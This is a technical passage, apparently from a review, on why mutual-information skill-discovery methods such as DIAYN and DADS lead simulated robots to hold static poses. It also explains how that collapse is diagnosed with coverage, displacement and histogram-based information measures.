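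Reinforcement learning also usually discounts later rewards, which increases the advantage of separating early. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value in Campos and colleagues' experiments, each step's reward counts 1% less than the one before. The returns become about 170 nats for the poses and 98 for the walks, so the poses earn 73% more. Longer episodes reduce this gap, but by less when rewards are discounted. Over 1,000 steps, the poses earn less than 5% more than the walks without discounting and 57% more with it.

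The toy case assumes that the discriminator can recognise the walks only by where the robot goes. If each walk also had its own posture, the walks could separate in 5 steps and earn the same 405 nats. Quick separation therefore increases the reward whether or not the robot travels. Eight poses held on the spot would have no reward advantage over eight distinctive ways of walking, but the poses are easier to learn.

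An agent may also accept a delay when it has no quicker way to become recognisable. Eysenbach and colleagues started an agent in a hallway that opened into a large room. DIAYN learned skills that overlapped in the hallway but left it, because they could separate in the room and collect more reward later. In the toy case, 312 nats after a 50-step wait is far better than no reward. Ant can become recognisable immediately by striking a pose, so it doesn't need to wait.

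### Novelty

The discriminator only learns from states that the agent has visited. Campos and colleagues worked out the effect on the reward for N equally likely skills, assuming perfect estimates wherever the agent has been. In a familiar state that only one skill visits, the discriminator gives that skill a probability of 1, so the reward is

log 1 + log N = log N

In a state that no skill has visited, there are no data about which skill is running. Campos and colleagues assume that the discriminator then gives every skill a probability of 1/N, and the reward is

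log(1/N) + log N = 0

With eight skills, an agent that enters an unfamiliar state loses 2.08 nats of reward per step, even if the discriminator could learn to recognise the skill perfectly there with more training. A discriminator with an extra "background" category for unseen states would assign the actual skill a probability close to zero in a new state, and the reward would fall towards minus infinity.

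The forward form gives the same result. For a skill z and the other skills zᵢ, the reward is

r = log N − log[1 + Σ p(s|zᵢ)/p(s|z)]

where the sum runs over the N − 1 other skills. If only z visits a state, every ratio is zero and the reward is log N. In a new state, all the densities approach zero. Campos and colleagues add the same tiny constant to each density to avoid dividing by zero, which makes every ratio approach 1. The sum is then N − 1, and the reward is log N − log N = 0.

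A small grid world with two skills that both start from the central tile illustrates this. A skill gets its highest reward, log 2, on tiles that it alone has visited. It gets zero on tiles that neither skill has visited and on tiles that both visit equally often. The reward therefore pushes each skill off the shared tiles, but once a skill has some tiles of its own, moving on to unvisited tiles lowers its reward.

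#### The maze experiments

Campos and colleagues then tested ten skills in mazes where the agent is a point that observes only its position. Each episode lasts 50 steps, and one of the mazes measures 10 by 10 units, with narrow passages between its rooms. They tried a reverse-form method similar to DIAYN and a forward-form method based on DADS that scores states instead of changes in state. With both methods, most skills went to different parts of the first room. Policies with random weights already reached those places, so training had mostly divided that area among the skills.

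The two methods also learned completely different skills depending on whether the agent started in the middle or on the left of a corridor 12 units long, though it could reach the same places from either position.

A point has no joints, so these skills cannot be poses. They move, but hardly further than an untrained policy. The result shows that novelty can restrict exploration even when skills differ only in position. On a robot with joints, the same mechanism would favour the states produced by the robot's first random movements, many of which are probably postures near the start.

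Campos and colleagues also proposed Explore, Discover and Learn (EDL), which uses the same information-theoretic objective but fixes the distribution of states in advance. A separate exploration algorithm or an oracle supplies the states, EDL divides them among the skills, and a policy then learns to reach them. Its skills covered the mazes much better, which suggests that the narrow coverage came from the way the other methods approximate the objective during training rather than from the objective itself. But two other differences could also explain part of the improvement. EDL needed an oracle to supply the states in the maze with narrow passages, and its reward came from a Gaussian centred on each skill's goal, which depends on distance.

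#### When the discriminator extrapolates

A trained network can still assign unequal probabilities to skills in a new state. Campos and colleagues found that the regions their discriminator assigned to skills extended into parts of the maze that no skill had visited. They also found that with the forward method, some skills had their highest reward in unexplored areas, and they attribute this to the Gaussian shape of the density model.

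For example, suppose the model represents two skills on a line as Gaussians with variance 1, centred at −1 and +1. At +1, the right-hand skill earns a reward of 0.57 nats. At +5, where neither skill has ever been, both densities are tiny, but the left-hand skill's is smaller by a factor of about 22,000. The reward there is therefore 0.69 nats, almost exactly log 2, so exploring further in the same direction would earn slightly more reward than staying at +1.

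The discriminator can also extrapolate badly. If a discriminator for eight skills gives the correct skill a probability of only 0.01 in a new state, the reward is 2.08 − 4.61 = −2.53 nats, which is worse than chance. The zero in Campos and colleagues' analysis is therefore an idealisation, but the reward still cannot exceed log N. An agent that already earns log N at every step cannot gain by going somewhere new, and may lose reward.

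#### Two kinds of uncertainty

Strouse, Baumli and colleagues call this problem pessimistic exploration in *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration* (2021). They trace it to two kinds of uncertainty in the discriminator that have the same effect on the reward. Aleatoric uncertainty arises when different skills visit the same states, and only a change in the policy can reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of training data, and the agent can reduce it by visiting the states again. To learn more skills, the agent should seek out epistemic uncertainty, but the standard reward discourages both kinds.

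Their remedy is to train several discriminators and reward the agent for visiting states where they disagree. The bonus, which they call DISDAIN (discriminator disagreement intrinsic reward), is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. With two skills and two discriminators, the bonus is 0 if both discriminators give each skill a probability of 0.5. If one gives the first skill 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1, the average prediction is still 0.5, with an entropy of 0.69 nats, but each prediction has an entropy of 0.33 nats, so the bonus is 0.37 nats. The ordinary skill reward is 0 in both cases because it uses the average prediction. The bonus distinguishes real overlap from missing data, and it disappears once the discriminators have trained on enough examples to agree.

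Strouse and colleagues tested the bonus in a grid world with four rooms and in 57 Atari games. It increased the effective number of skills (2 to the power of the average reward in bits) and helped more than general-purpose exploration bonuses. This suggests that pessimistic exploration limits skill learning in practice. But neither setting involved a jointed robot, which could gain more recognisable skills just by learning more poses.

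*Versatile Skill Control via Self-supervised Adversarial Imitation of Unlabeled Mixed Motions* (2022) applies the idea to the start of training, when the policy has not yet learned to respond to the label and the agent may behave similarly under every label. The discriminator then cannot learn to recognise the skills, so the reward gives the policy no information about how to diversify. The paper calls this a dead loop. Much of the discriminator's uncertainty is aleatoric by Strouse and colleagues' definitions, because the skills overlap. Training can escape only when some difference between the skills appears and the discriminator detects it. On a robot with many joints, the first such difference is likely to be in posture.

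#### Is the missing novelty reward a flaw?

Božić and colleagues accept that DIAYN explores poorly on Half Cheetah but dispute that the zero reward in new states is a mistake. An agent that maximises empowerment should value states where it has learned its own influence and be neutral about new ones. They attribute the poor exploration to the constant high reward in familiar states, which gives the agent little incentive to explore further.

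This seems compatible with Campos and colleagues' analysis, because whether the agent explores depends on the difference between the rewards in familiar states and elsewhere. If familiar states gave no reward, a reward of zero elsewhere would not deter the agent. Novelty therefore explains why training stays with the first recognisable skills it finds, but ease or time is also needed to explain why those skills are small.

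### How VIC and DADS differ from DIAYN

| Explanation | VIC | DIAYN | DADS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease | Applies, probably more strongly because rewards are rare | Applies | Applies |
| Predictability | Concerns the final state only | Concerns the label at every step | Concerns each next state |
| Time | No effect if every skill runs for a fixed number of steps | Favours early separation | Favours early distinct changes, but not held poses |
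| Novelty | Applies, and its authors reported it | Applies | Depends on how the dynamics model extrapolates |

VIC only gives a reward when the option ends. If options last 200 steps, skills earn log 8 whether they separate after 5 steps or 50. A robot could walk somewhere and stop, and it would only need to stop in a repeatable state to be predictable. This removes one reason to prefer poses, but it makes walking harder to learn because the agent receives no feedback along the way. Park and colleagues note that a reward at every step is easier and more stable to optimise than one for the whole trajectory.

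Random endings reintroduce time pressure. In the simplest grid experiment by Gregor and colleagues, options had a 5% chance of ending at each step. An option therefore had a 77% chance of lasting 5 steps, but less than an 8% chance of lasting 50. One that took 50 steps to become recognisable would rarely be rewarded.

In the original VIC paper, Gregor and colleagues described why their algorithm discourages exploration. They wanted the agent to try new states, which might lead to new options. But the discriminator has not been trained on a new state and probably infers the wrong option there, so the agent gets a low reward and becomes less likely to return. The algorithm represented the options in familiar regions well but seemed to fail to find options in new ones.

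This was one reason for developing the second version of VIC, which treats actions as options. Its inference model can learn from any experience, including random exploration, by predicting which actions led to the final state. In a 25-by-25 grid with four rooms and no noise, agents learned to pass straight through the narrow doors and averaged 6.0 nats, equivalent to about 403 reachable states. A random agent would rarely have left its room on a trajectory of similar length. Both versions maximise information about the final state, so this result also suggests that the exploration problem came from how the first version was trained.

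VIC has another feature that may discourage some static skills. Each option starts where the previous one stopped, while DIAYN keeps the same skill for a whole episode. Božić and colleagues point out that if a robot ended up on its back and could not recover, all its later options would look alike and receive little reward. DIAYN has no such penalty because the robot does not switch skills before the episode ends. But chaining options would not penalise a pose that the robot can easily leave.

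DADS also gives a reward at every step, but it rewards distinct changes in the state. A robot that raises one leg soon reaches the joint's limit, while a robot that walks north can keep changing its position. Campos and colleagues write that modelling changes in the state favours gaits in different directions when the state includes the agent's position. This discourages small movements but doesn't rule them out, because a leg can twitch back and forth in a recognisable way.

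### What works against stillness

DIAYN's bonus for random actions should discourage skills that depend on precise control. Eysenbach and colleagues varied the bonus's weight for a point moving around a box. With a low weight, the skills travelled large distances in different directions but left much of the box unexplored. A higher weight made them visit a wider range of states, and an even higher one made them hard to tell apart. In this experiment, the skills travelled far without much of the bonus, which mostly spread each skill out.

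When two skills split an N-by-N grid in half, the bonus also favours large territories, because each skill has to avoid one of its four moves along the border. Eysenbach and colleagues give the average action entropy as log 4 × (1 − 1/(2N)), which is 5% below the maximum of log 4 on a 10-by-10 grid and closer to it on larger ones.

A Half Cheetah on its back, however, could kick at random and still be recognisably on its back. The entropy bonus may also be too small to outweigh the reward for becoming distinguishable early. At DIAYN's weight of 0.1, choosing randomly among four moves earns at most 28 nats over 200 steps, while the poses in the toy case earn 94 nats more than the walks. A robot with continuous actions would have a different entropy, so this comparison only gives a sense of scale. VIC has no such bonus, and *Direct then Diffuse* warns that very random policies scatter their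 final states, which makes each skill less reliable.

*Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) explains that some recent methods use the forward form to improve exploration through its state-entropy term, H(S). Whether the term helps depends on how a method estimates it. Campos and colleagues analyze methods that, like DADS, estimate p(s) from the states that the skills already visit. Under the assumptions of their analysis, the reward for a new state is still zero with that estimate.

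In some environments, staying still can also lower the agent's reward. In Hopper, a one-legged robot, and Inverted Pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart, the episode ends as soon as the agent loses its balance. Božić and colleagues found that most of DIAYN's 50 skills learned to balance in these environments. Falling early leaves the skills in similar states and cuts off all later rewards. In the toy case, a robot that became recognisable at step 5 and fell at step 20 would earn 31 nats instead of 405. The same per-step reward that favours quick poses on Ant therefore favours staying upright here. Staying upright does not require travel, though, and one of the Hopper skills tiptoed on the spot.

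Adding a second reward can lead training to larger movements. Rho and colleagues trained Ant robots to play a form of sumo, in which a robot wins by pushing its opponent out of the arena and loses if it falls. The policy that controls the joints received a reward for playing well plus the usual log q(z|s) for being recognisable. Rho and colleagues think the game shapes which behaviours emerge, while mutual information mainly attaches them to different labels. People could then steer an Ant through a maze by choosing among the learned skills, without further training.

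## How static-skill collapse is diagnosed

During DIAYN training, the discriminator's accuracy and the average reward don't reveal static-skill collapse, because both approach their maximum whether the skills are distinct poses or distinct walks. The estimated mutual information is also high, since it is the average of that reward. A low reward indicates that the skills overlap or that the discriminator is too weak to separate them, and a high reward rules out both problems, but the robot may still be standing in place.

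*BRAXLINES* (Gu, Diaz and colleagues, 2021), which presents a toolkit for training simulated robots without task rewards, gives further reasons not to judge skills by this reward. The reward changes as the discriminator trains, so the same behaviour can score differently from one round to the next. Its scale also depends on whether the labels are discrete or continuous. To diagnose collapse, one has to run the finished skills and use a fixed procedure to measure what the robot does.

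### Plots and videos

The simplest check is to run each skill several times and draw the robot's path from above, with one colour per skill. Static skills appear as a small tangle around the starting point. The scale of the axes matters, because when each method has its own axes, a shuffle of a few centimetres can fill as much of the page as a long walk. Park and colleagues warn readers about this in an enlarged version of their Ant and Humanoid plots, which uses separate axes for each method.

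An overhead plot of a robot's path leaves out the joints, so it cannot show whether a robot that stays put is posing, spinning or lying on its back. Videos can show this, but Gu and colleagues point out that such judgements are hard to make objective or to automate. Ten training runs with 50 skills each would produce 500 videos, and a paper can only show a few.

### Coverage and displacement

State coverage measures how widely the plotted trajectories spread. Park and colleagues run 200 trajectories with randomly drawn labels and count how many 1-by-1 cells of the horizontal plane the robot enters. For robot arms, they count the 0.1-by-0.1 cells the target object enters.

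The count depends on the grid. An Ant that starts where four cells meet can score 4 by swaying, while one that starts in the middle of a cell can walk 0.4 units and score 1. The count also pools all the skills, so it does not show whether a given label reliably leads to a particular place. Eight skills score 100 whether each wanders at random over the same 100 cells or each covers its own share of them.

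Displacement is the distance between the first and last state of an episode, ‖s_T − s₀‖. Park and colleagues compute it over all the standardised state variables and compare the average with that of a random policy. Displacement has no obvious threshold for "static", so they use the random policy as a baseline for how much the state changes without learning. On HalfCheetah and Ant, DIAYN and DADS had lower average displacement than the random policy.

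Displacement combines the changes in every variable, so it doesn't show which ones changed. If each of Ant's eight joint angles changes by one unit and nothing else does, the distance is √8, or 2.8. An Ant that travels 2.8 units and ends in its starting posture gets the same score. A robot that runs a full lap and stops where it began scores close to zero, because displacement compares only the first and last states.

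The random policy can also be a misleading baseline. A humanoid robot acting at random soon falls over, which greatly changes its height and body angle. A robot that has learned to stay upright could therefore score lower than the random policy, although balancing is much harder than falling.

### Correlation between labels and state variables

With continuous labels, one can calculate the correlation between each label coordinate and each state variable. The resulting matrix shows which parts of the state the label controls. Park and colleagues did this for skills from their method, Lipschitz-constrained Skill Discovery (LSD), which rewards distance travelled. On Ant, the labels correlated with horizontal position and hardly at all with the leg joints.

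The legs were moving all the time, but they swing back and forth, so their angles at any given moment have no steady linear relation to the direction of travel. Correlation misses any relation that has no linear component. If a robot's speed depended on the size of a label but not on its sign, the correlation would be zero for labels distributed evenly around zero, even though the label determined the speed exactly.

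Correlation also doesn't depend on absolute distance. In the earlier noisy example, s = εz + noise, the correlation is ε/√(ε² + σ²), which is 0.995 whenever the movement is ten times the noise. A drift of one centimetre and a walk of ten metres can therefore produce identical correlation matrices. A large entry for a joint angle and a small one for position suggests posing, but confirming it still requires the displacement in metres.

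### Downstream performance during training

Skills are meant to help with later tasks, so they can be tested on one. Park and colleagues freeze the skills and train a second policy, the controller, which receives the task's reward and chooses a skill every 25 steps on HalfCheetah and Ant, or every 125 on Humanoid. They run this test with skills saved after 500,000 and after 2 million episodes to see what further skill training does.

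If a task requires movement and the score on it falls as skill training continues, the objective may be driving the skills towards stillness. Park and colleagues give this explanation for the falling scores of DIAYN and DADS on a task in which HalfCheetah has to jump hurdles. The score alone can't establish this, because a controller may do badly for other reasons, such as too little training or skills that are hard to combine. Gu and colleagues make the more general criticism that task performance may not match the quality of the behaviours.

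A simpler test is to try every skill on the task and report the best score. Meier and Mujika (2022), in *Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning with Neural Reward Functions*, did this with 50 skills and the simulator's standard reward for running forwards. This test needs no controller, but the best score can be high even if only one skill runs and the other 49 stand still.

### Mutual information with a single variable

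Training maximises the information between the label and the whole state. Gu and colleagues instead estimate the information between the label and one or two variables that a person has picked out, such as the robot's horizontal velocity. Their estimate replaces the trained model with simple counting:

1. Choose a variable and divide its range into bins.
2. Draw N skill labels from the prior, and run each skill for M episodes of T steps.
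3. For each skill, count how often the variable falls into each bin, and calculate the entropy hₙ of those proportions.
4. Pool the counts of all the skills, and calculate the entropy h of the pooled proportions.
5. Subtract the average of the hₙ from h.

This is the forward form, H(S) − H(S|Z), applied to a histogram. Meier and Mujika adopted the procedure, using 1,000 bins between −10 and 10, each 0.02 wide. Following Gu and colleagues, they counted only the second half of each trajectory, because the starting state does not depend on the skill label.

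Suppose there are eight skills and the variable is velocity. The robots might hold poses, with each skill's velocity spread evenly over the same four bins around zero. They might walk, with each skill occupying four bins of its own. Or they might wander, with every skill spread over all 32 bins. In nats:

| Behaviour | Pooled entropy h | Average entropy of one skill | Estimated information |
|---|---|---|---|
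| Eight poses | log 4 = 1.39 | log 4 = 1.39 | 0 |
| Eight walks | log 32 = 3.47 | log 4 = 1.39 | log 8 = 2.08 |
| Eight wanderers | log 32 = 3.47 | log 32 = 3.47 | 0 |

A discriminator that uses joint angles would give the poses the maximum score, but here they score zero. The wanderers also score zero, so telling the two apart requires the pooled entropy.

#### Results for velocity

Gu and colleagues trained DIAYN with eight skills, giving the discriminator either the robot's horizontal velocity alone or the full observation. Meier and Mujika reprinted those results for comparison and added their own measurements. The table gives the estimated mutual information between the skill label and forward velocity, averaged over ten runs. The maximum for eight skills is 2.08 nats, or 3 bits.

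| Method | What the method's model reads | HalfCheetah | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAYN | Horizontal velocity | 1.82 | 1.12 | 0.93 |
| DIAYN | Full observation | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| DADS | Full observation | not given | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Meier and Mujika's method | Full observation | 1.40 | 1.33 | 1.29 |

(Meier and Mujika's table has 0.07 for full-observation DIAYN on Ant, but the table by Gu and colleagues that they credit has 0.034. Either value is close to zero.)

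On Ant, velocity barely depended on the skill label when the discriminator received the full state, and videos showed the robot just holding slightly different poses. Gu and colleagues explain that some variables respond more readily to the agent's actions than others, so training often diversifies the easiest one first. With the same robot and learning algorithm, training evidently could produce distinct ways of moving, but only when the discriminator had to tell skills apart by velocity alone.

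With the full observation, DADS did somewhat better than DIAYN, which fits its reward for changes in the state. It still fell far short of the versions that read velocity. Meier and Mujika's own method does not maximise mutual information. It trains one skill after another, each with a new learned reward for states just beyond those the previous skills reached. In their experiments the agent could not observe its horizontal position, so velocity could identify a skill but distance travelled could not. The comparison between methods is approximate, because the ceiling rises with the number of skills and they let their method keep adding skills.

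HalfCheetah is a different case. Full-observation DIAYN had higher pooled entropy than the version that read velocity (5.52 against 5.16), but far less information. The robot moved at a wide range of speeds, but the skill label only weakly determined the speed. The skills were therefore not static, but entropy alone would have made them look like a success.

Gu and colleagues also estimated the mutual information between the skill label and each of the first 30 variables in Ant's observation. When the discriminator received only velocity, the label gained control over velocity and one of the torso's rotation angles, but lost some control over the torso's height and other rotation angles. They suggest that an Ant running in different directions keeps its orientation around the vertical axis steady, so the label gains control over that variable even though the discriminator doesn't receive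 it.

They used the same estimate to compare training choices. Spectral normalisation of a discriminator that took velocity as input raised both the information and the entropy on Ant and Humanoid.

#### Limits of the estimate

Mutual information ignores distance even when it is restricted to one variable. Suppose eight skills move slowly at steady speeds 0.1 units apart, from −0.35 to 0.35, and each speed varies by less than 0.02. No two skills share a bin, so their mutual information is log 8, the same as for eight skills that run at very different speeds. The bin width is the only length scale in the calculation, and it matters only for differences about as small as a bin.

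Small estimates are also unreliable. A histogram built from n independent samples that fill K bins underestimates entropy by about (K − 1)/(2n) nats. This bias is larger for each skill's entropy than for the pooled entropy, which uses more data, so the estimated information is too high. If eight identical skills each fill 200 bins with 2,000 samples, the estimate is about 0.04 nats instead of zero. A value like Ant's 0.034 should therefore count as no detectable information rather than a small amount of control.

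The pooled entropy of velocity is a poor measure of travel. On Ant, it was 5.04 with the full observation and 5.56 with velocity alone, which is much smaller than the difference in information. A robot that rocks on the spot constantly changes its velocity, so it can fill many narrow velocity bins without going anywhere.

Gu and colleagues offer a second measure, called latent goal reaching, that depends on distance. They choose a goal, such as a target velocity, use the discriminator to infer which skill fits it, run that skill, and measure the squared difference between the goal and what the robot achieves. On Ant, DIAYN scored −2.26 with velocity and −3.01 with the full observation, where zero would be perfect. The score also depends on the choice of goals and on the discriminator, which might pick the wrong skill when another could have reached the goal.

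### Where information and entropy come apart

HalfCheetah's high entropy and low information are not a quirk of that robot. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Ensemble Exploration for Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, estimated both quantities for several methods with ten skills in a two-dimensional maze. For the information, they trained a neural network T(s,z) to give high scores to states paired with their true labels and low scores to states paired with random labels. The estimate is

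E_true pairs[T(s,z)] − log E_random pairs[exp T(s,z)],

which is a lower bound on the mutual information. For the entropy, they used the distance from each state to its k-th nearest neighbour, which is large when the states are spread out.

CIC, a method that explores by maximising state entropy, had the highest entropy and by far the lowest information. Its trajectories filled the maze, but the label hardly affected where they went. DIAYN and DADS learned skills that were easy to tell apart but covered little of the maze. Bai and colleagues' own method, CeSD, rewards each skill for exploring its own region and, with an adjustable weight, for staying out of the others' regions. With a weight of 0.1, the skills mixed much as CIC's did. Weights of 1 to 2 separated them, and weights of 10 or more could hinder exploration by overemphasising separation.

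As in the earlier mazes, the agent is a point, so these results concern narrow coverage and not posing, but they show that neither quantity can replace the other. Nearest-neighbour entropy also stops reflecting the distance between skills once each skill's states form a tight cluster of more than k points, because each state's k nearest neighbours are then all in its own cluster.

### Telling collapse from its look-alikes

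Several other failures leave an agent with few useful skills, and they are easy to mistake for static-skill collapse if only one measurement is used. In this table, the chosen variables are those that matter for the intended use, such as horizontal position.

| Outcome | Discriminator accuracy | Movement in the chosen variables | Information between label and chosen variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static-skill collapse | High | Little | Usually near zero, but high if tiny movements are very regular |
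| All labels produce one behaviour | Chance level | Little or a lot | Near zero |
| Weak discriminator | Low | Little or a lot | High if the skills differ in these variables |
| Wide but inconsistent wandering | Low, or high if posture identifies the skill | A lot | Near zero |
| Reliable travel to different places | High | A lot | High |

Even when the reward favours distance, an agent can learn the same behaviour for every label. Park and colleagues describe how this could happen in LSD, which rewards the agent for moving a learned summary of the state in the direction of the label. Suppose two skills, labelled (1, 0) and (0, 1), both walk the same 10 units, which raises the first number of the summary by 10. The rewards are 10 and 0, so the agent averages 5 without having learned two different skills. Both skills would show large displacement, but a discriminator could only guess which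 label was in use. Park and colleagues prevent this collapse by centring the labels on zero. With (1, −1) and (−1, 1), the same walk earns 10 and −10, which average zero.

A weak discriminator is easy to test for by keeping the skills fixed, recording the states they visit, and training a larger classifier on those states. If the classifier is much more accurate than the discriminator, the skills were already distinguishable. The histogram estimate provides a similar check for the variables it covers, since it uses no trained model.

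Meier and Mujika's experiments include a clear case of wandering. They tested two exploration methods, RND and Disagreement, which reward an agent for reaching states where its models' predictions are inaccurate or differ from one another. Neither method learns labelled skills, so Meier and Mujika saved the policy at regular intervals and treated each saved copy as a skill. On Ant, these copies covered large regions of velocity space, but the mutual information between copy and forward velocity was only 0.26 for RND and 0.08 for Disagreement. The best copy earned a reward for running forwards of only about 9 with RND and −170 with Disagreement, compared with 2,506 with Meier and Mujika's method.

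On Humanoid, the same two methods scored 0.94 and 1.05. Meier and Mujika suggest that an unstable body forces each policy to be more specific. They had tuned both methods to maximise this measure, which makes the low scores on Ant stronger evidence and the high scores on Humanoid weaker evidence.

Averages can also hide a partial collapse, in which only some of the labels produce the same behaviour. In *Task Adaptation from Skills*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) propose checking the worst skill. For each skill, they compute the mutual information between the state and a yes-or-no variable that records whether that skill is running. They call the minimum over skills LSEPIN. With eight equally likely and fully distinct skills, LSEPIN is 0.54 bits. If two of them become identical, the total mutual information falls from 3 bits to 2.75, while LSEPIN falls to 0.29. LSEPIN is still based on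 mutual information, so eight distinct static poses would also score 0.54 bits.

### Static relative to what?

All of these tests require someone to choose what to measure. State coverage uses the horizontal plane, the Braxlines estimate uses velocity, and a downstream test uses a particular task. Displacement includes every variable, but someone must first decide how many radians of knee movement count as much as a metre of travel. One could object that the measures just penalise DIAYN for failing to satisfy a preference that its objective doesn't include.

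No neutral measure exists, as the objection says. The mutual information between skills and states cannot provide one because it is invariant to the metric, and any distance depends on a choice of units. Gu and colleagues list as a limitation that the user must supply a small set of variables in which ordinary distance makes sense. Park and colleagues acknowledge something similar about LSD, whose skills depend on which states are furthest away after normalisation.

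The choice of measure can change which skills count as static. When Park and colleagues trained LSD with 16 discrete skills on Ant, they counted five that travelled, six that rotated, three that posed and two that flipped over. The rotating skills are close to static when measured by horizontal coverage, but they are the useful ones for a task in the same paper that rewards Ant for turning on the spot to face a random direction. A robot that had to hold its legs in particular positions for an inspection would need the posing skills.

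One might try to avoid the choice by considering every possible task. Yang and colleagues define a worst-case adaptation cost, which looks for the task whose ideal distribution of states is furthest from that of the nearest learned skill. This treats a task that rewards a particular knee angle as being just as important as one that rewards crossing a room. It also measures "furthest" with KL divergence, which brings back the indifference to distance. (They propose a version of their skill-learning objective based on Wasserstein distance, but that requires someone to choose a metric.)

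The diagnosis is not arbitrary as long as the researchers state which variables they chose. Gu and colleagues' results support the claim that the label had no detectable control over Ant's horizontal velocity in full-observation DIAYN, but not the broader claim that the skills lacked diversity, since they may have differed clearly in their joint angles. If the goal is a robot that can navigate, the narrower claim is enough to call the training a failure.

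## What DIAYN and DADS learned in locomotion

The papers that introduced DIAYN and DADS reported robots that walked, ran and hopped. Later papers trained the same methods on some of the same robots and mostly got poses. Differences in the inputs to the discriminator or dynamics model explain part of this disagreement. Most of the original DADS results on Ant relied on the x-y prior, which gives the model only the robot's horizontal position. The original DIAYN results, with one exception, used no such prior, so their disagreement with the later results must have another cause.

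### What the original papers reported

Eysenbach and colleagues trained DIAYN on three robots from OpenAI Gym, a collection of standard test environments. Half Cheetah learned to run in both directions at various speeds, do flips and fall over. Hopper learned to balance, hop forwards and backwards, and dive. Ant learned to jump, flip onto its back, turn on the spot and walk along many kinds of curve, but not in a straight line.

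The discriminator received the full state in all of these runs. Eysenbach and colleagues scored each skill on the benchmark's standard reward, which was not used in training. On Half Cheetah, this score is good evidence of travel. Skills that ran forwards scored well above zero and skills that ran backwards scored well below it, while running in place, flopping on the nose and backflips all scored about −100.

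The Ant scores are harder to interpret. The benchmark gives a bonus for every step the robot survives and subtracts a penalty for effort, so an Ant that does nothing earns about 1,000 over a full episode. None of the learned skills ran straight ahead and beat that score. Eysenbach and colleagues attribute this to the skills mostly moving in arcs, which gain little ground forward. But an Ant that used its motors to hold a pose would also score somewhat below 1,000. Some skills did well when scored on distance from the starting point, which shows that the best skills travelled, but not how many of the others did.

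A navigation task gives stronger evidence. Ant started at the centre of a square with 4-metre sides and earned a reward of 1 each time it reached the next of five waypoints at the corners. A controller chose a DIAYN skill every 100 steps. The first corner was 2.8 metres from the start and the robot had to come within 0.5 metres of it, so it had to travel at least 2.3 metres to earn anything. Eysenbach and colleagues report that controllers using DIAYN skills outperformed standard reinforcement learning algorithms on this task. Skills that only held poses probably could not have done this.

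"Diversity Is All You Need" also tested a second version on this task, in which the discriminator read only the robot's centre of mass. With this prior, the controller did better still. The paper states that none of its other results used the prior.

Sharma and colleagues reported that DADS taught Half Cheetah to run forwards and backwards with several gaits, Ant to walk in many directions, and Humanoid, a simulated human body, to walk with varied gaits. They attribute the robots' staying upright to DADS's reward for predictable movement, which discourages Half Cheetah from flipping, for example, because the landing is hard to predict. The reward favoured steady walking over tumbling here, although it may also favour holding a pose over walking.

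On Ant, however, they used the x-y prior in every test of how well the skills could reach goals, for both DADS and their DIAYN baseline. With the prior, DADS learned skills that moved Ant across the ground, and a planner could chain them to steer it towards goals up to 30 metres away. The planner's performance declined gradually with distance.

Sharma and colleagues also trained Ant on the full observation and plotted the resulting paths. They found that the reward for predictability alone made repeated runs of a skill fairly consistent, and the prior made them more so. They measured inconsistency as the spread of the robot's position across runs divided by its distance from the origin. An Ant that drifts 10 centimetres with a spread of 1 centimetre scores 0.1, the same as one that walks 10 metres with a spread of 1 metre. A low score therefore doesn't show that the full-observation skills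 moved Ant far.

| Paper | Method and robot | What the learned model dealt with | Reported skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eysenbach and colleagues | DIAYN, Half Cheetah and Hopper | Full state | Running, hopping, flipping, balancing |
| Eysenbach and colleagues | DIAYN, Ant | Full state | Jumping, walking in curves, turning |
| Eysenbach and colleagues | DIAYN, Ant (second version for the waypoint task) | Centre of mass | Better navigation |
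| Sharma and colleagues | DADS, Ant (main results) | Horizontal position only | Walking in many directions |
| Sharma and colleagues | DADS, Ant (comparison) | Full observation | Less consistent paths |
| Sharma and colleagues | DADS, Humanoid | Full observation | Walking with varied gaits |
| Sharma and colleagues | DIAYN, Ant (baseline) | Horizontal position only | Widely scattered paths |

The Humanoid result is the main evidence that DADS can produce walking without the x-y prior. The model did not receive the robot's absolute position, but it had to predict the change in position at each step, along with changes in everything else. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps, compared with 200 for Ant, and Sharma and colleagues note that longer episodes help filter out unstable skills.

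### What the x-y prior changes

The x-y prior hides posture from the learned model, so an agent trained with DIAYN can earn reward only by being somewhere distinctive, and one trained with DADS only by moving across the ground in a distinctive way. Sharma and colleagues write that their DIAYN baseline needed the prior to learn competitive navigation skills. This was an early sign, in 2019, that DIAYN with the full state might not learn to move far on Ant.

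Even with the prior, the two methods produced different results. Repeated runs of one DIAYN skill scattered widely. A controller could not reach its goals by combining DIAYN skills, but the same kind of controller succeeded with DADS skills. This is consistent with their rewards, since a DIAYN skill earns the full reward anywhere in its own region, however it gets there, while the DADS reward depends on how well a model predicts each move.

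The prior also doesn't remove saturation, so skills that already lead to recognisable places get no extra reward for going further. In tests on Ant by Park and colleagues, versions of DIAYN and DADS with the prior both travelled less far than LSD, the group's own method, which rewards distance. They list DIAYN with the prior among the methods that could not learn far-reaching locomotion.

In those versions, Park and colleagues not only restricted the discriminator or dynamics model to the horizontal position but also hid that position from the policy. A policy that can't observe its position can't stop when it reaches its own area, so the simplest way to end up somewhere distinctive is to keep moving in one direction. Hiding the position may therefore account for some of the travel. Gu and colleagues gave DIAYN's discriminator only the robot's velocity, and their experiment is a cleaner test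 of the effect of the discriminator's input.

Park and colleagues used a toy environment in which the agent was a point on a plane, with no joints. It could move up to one unit along each axis at every step, and training episodes lasted ten steps. The version of DIAYN that hides the position from the policy, trained from a fixed starting point, could reach every test goal within 10 units of the start along each axis, the farthest the agent could get during training. Because the agent had no posture to vary, it had to travel to make its skills recognisable. Its success rate fell to 15% when the goals could lie up to 80 units away. Park and colleagues suspect that, for these unfamiliar goals, the discriminator produced labels that had rarely been used to train the policy. Ordinary DIAYN, which they trained from random starting points, reached only 41% of the goals in the nearest range, which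 they take as a sign that the varied starting points harmed its performance.

Using the prior requires a person to know in advance that horizontal position matters. It also narrows the skills, since the agent isn't rewarded for turning on the spot or flipping over. This may be worthwhile for a robot that only needs to navigate, but the method then no longer discovers on its own what the robot can do.

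### Poses on Ant

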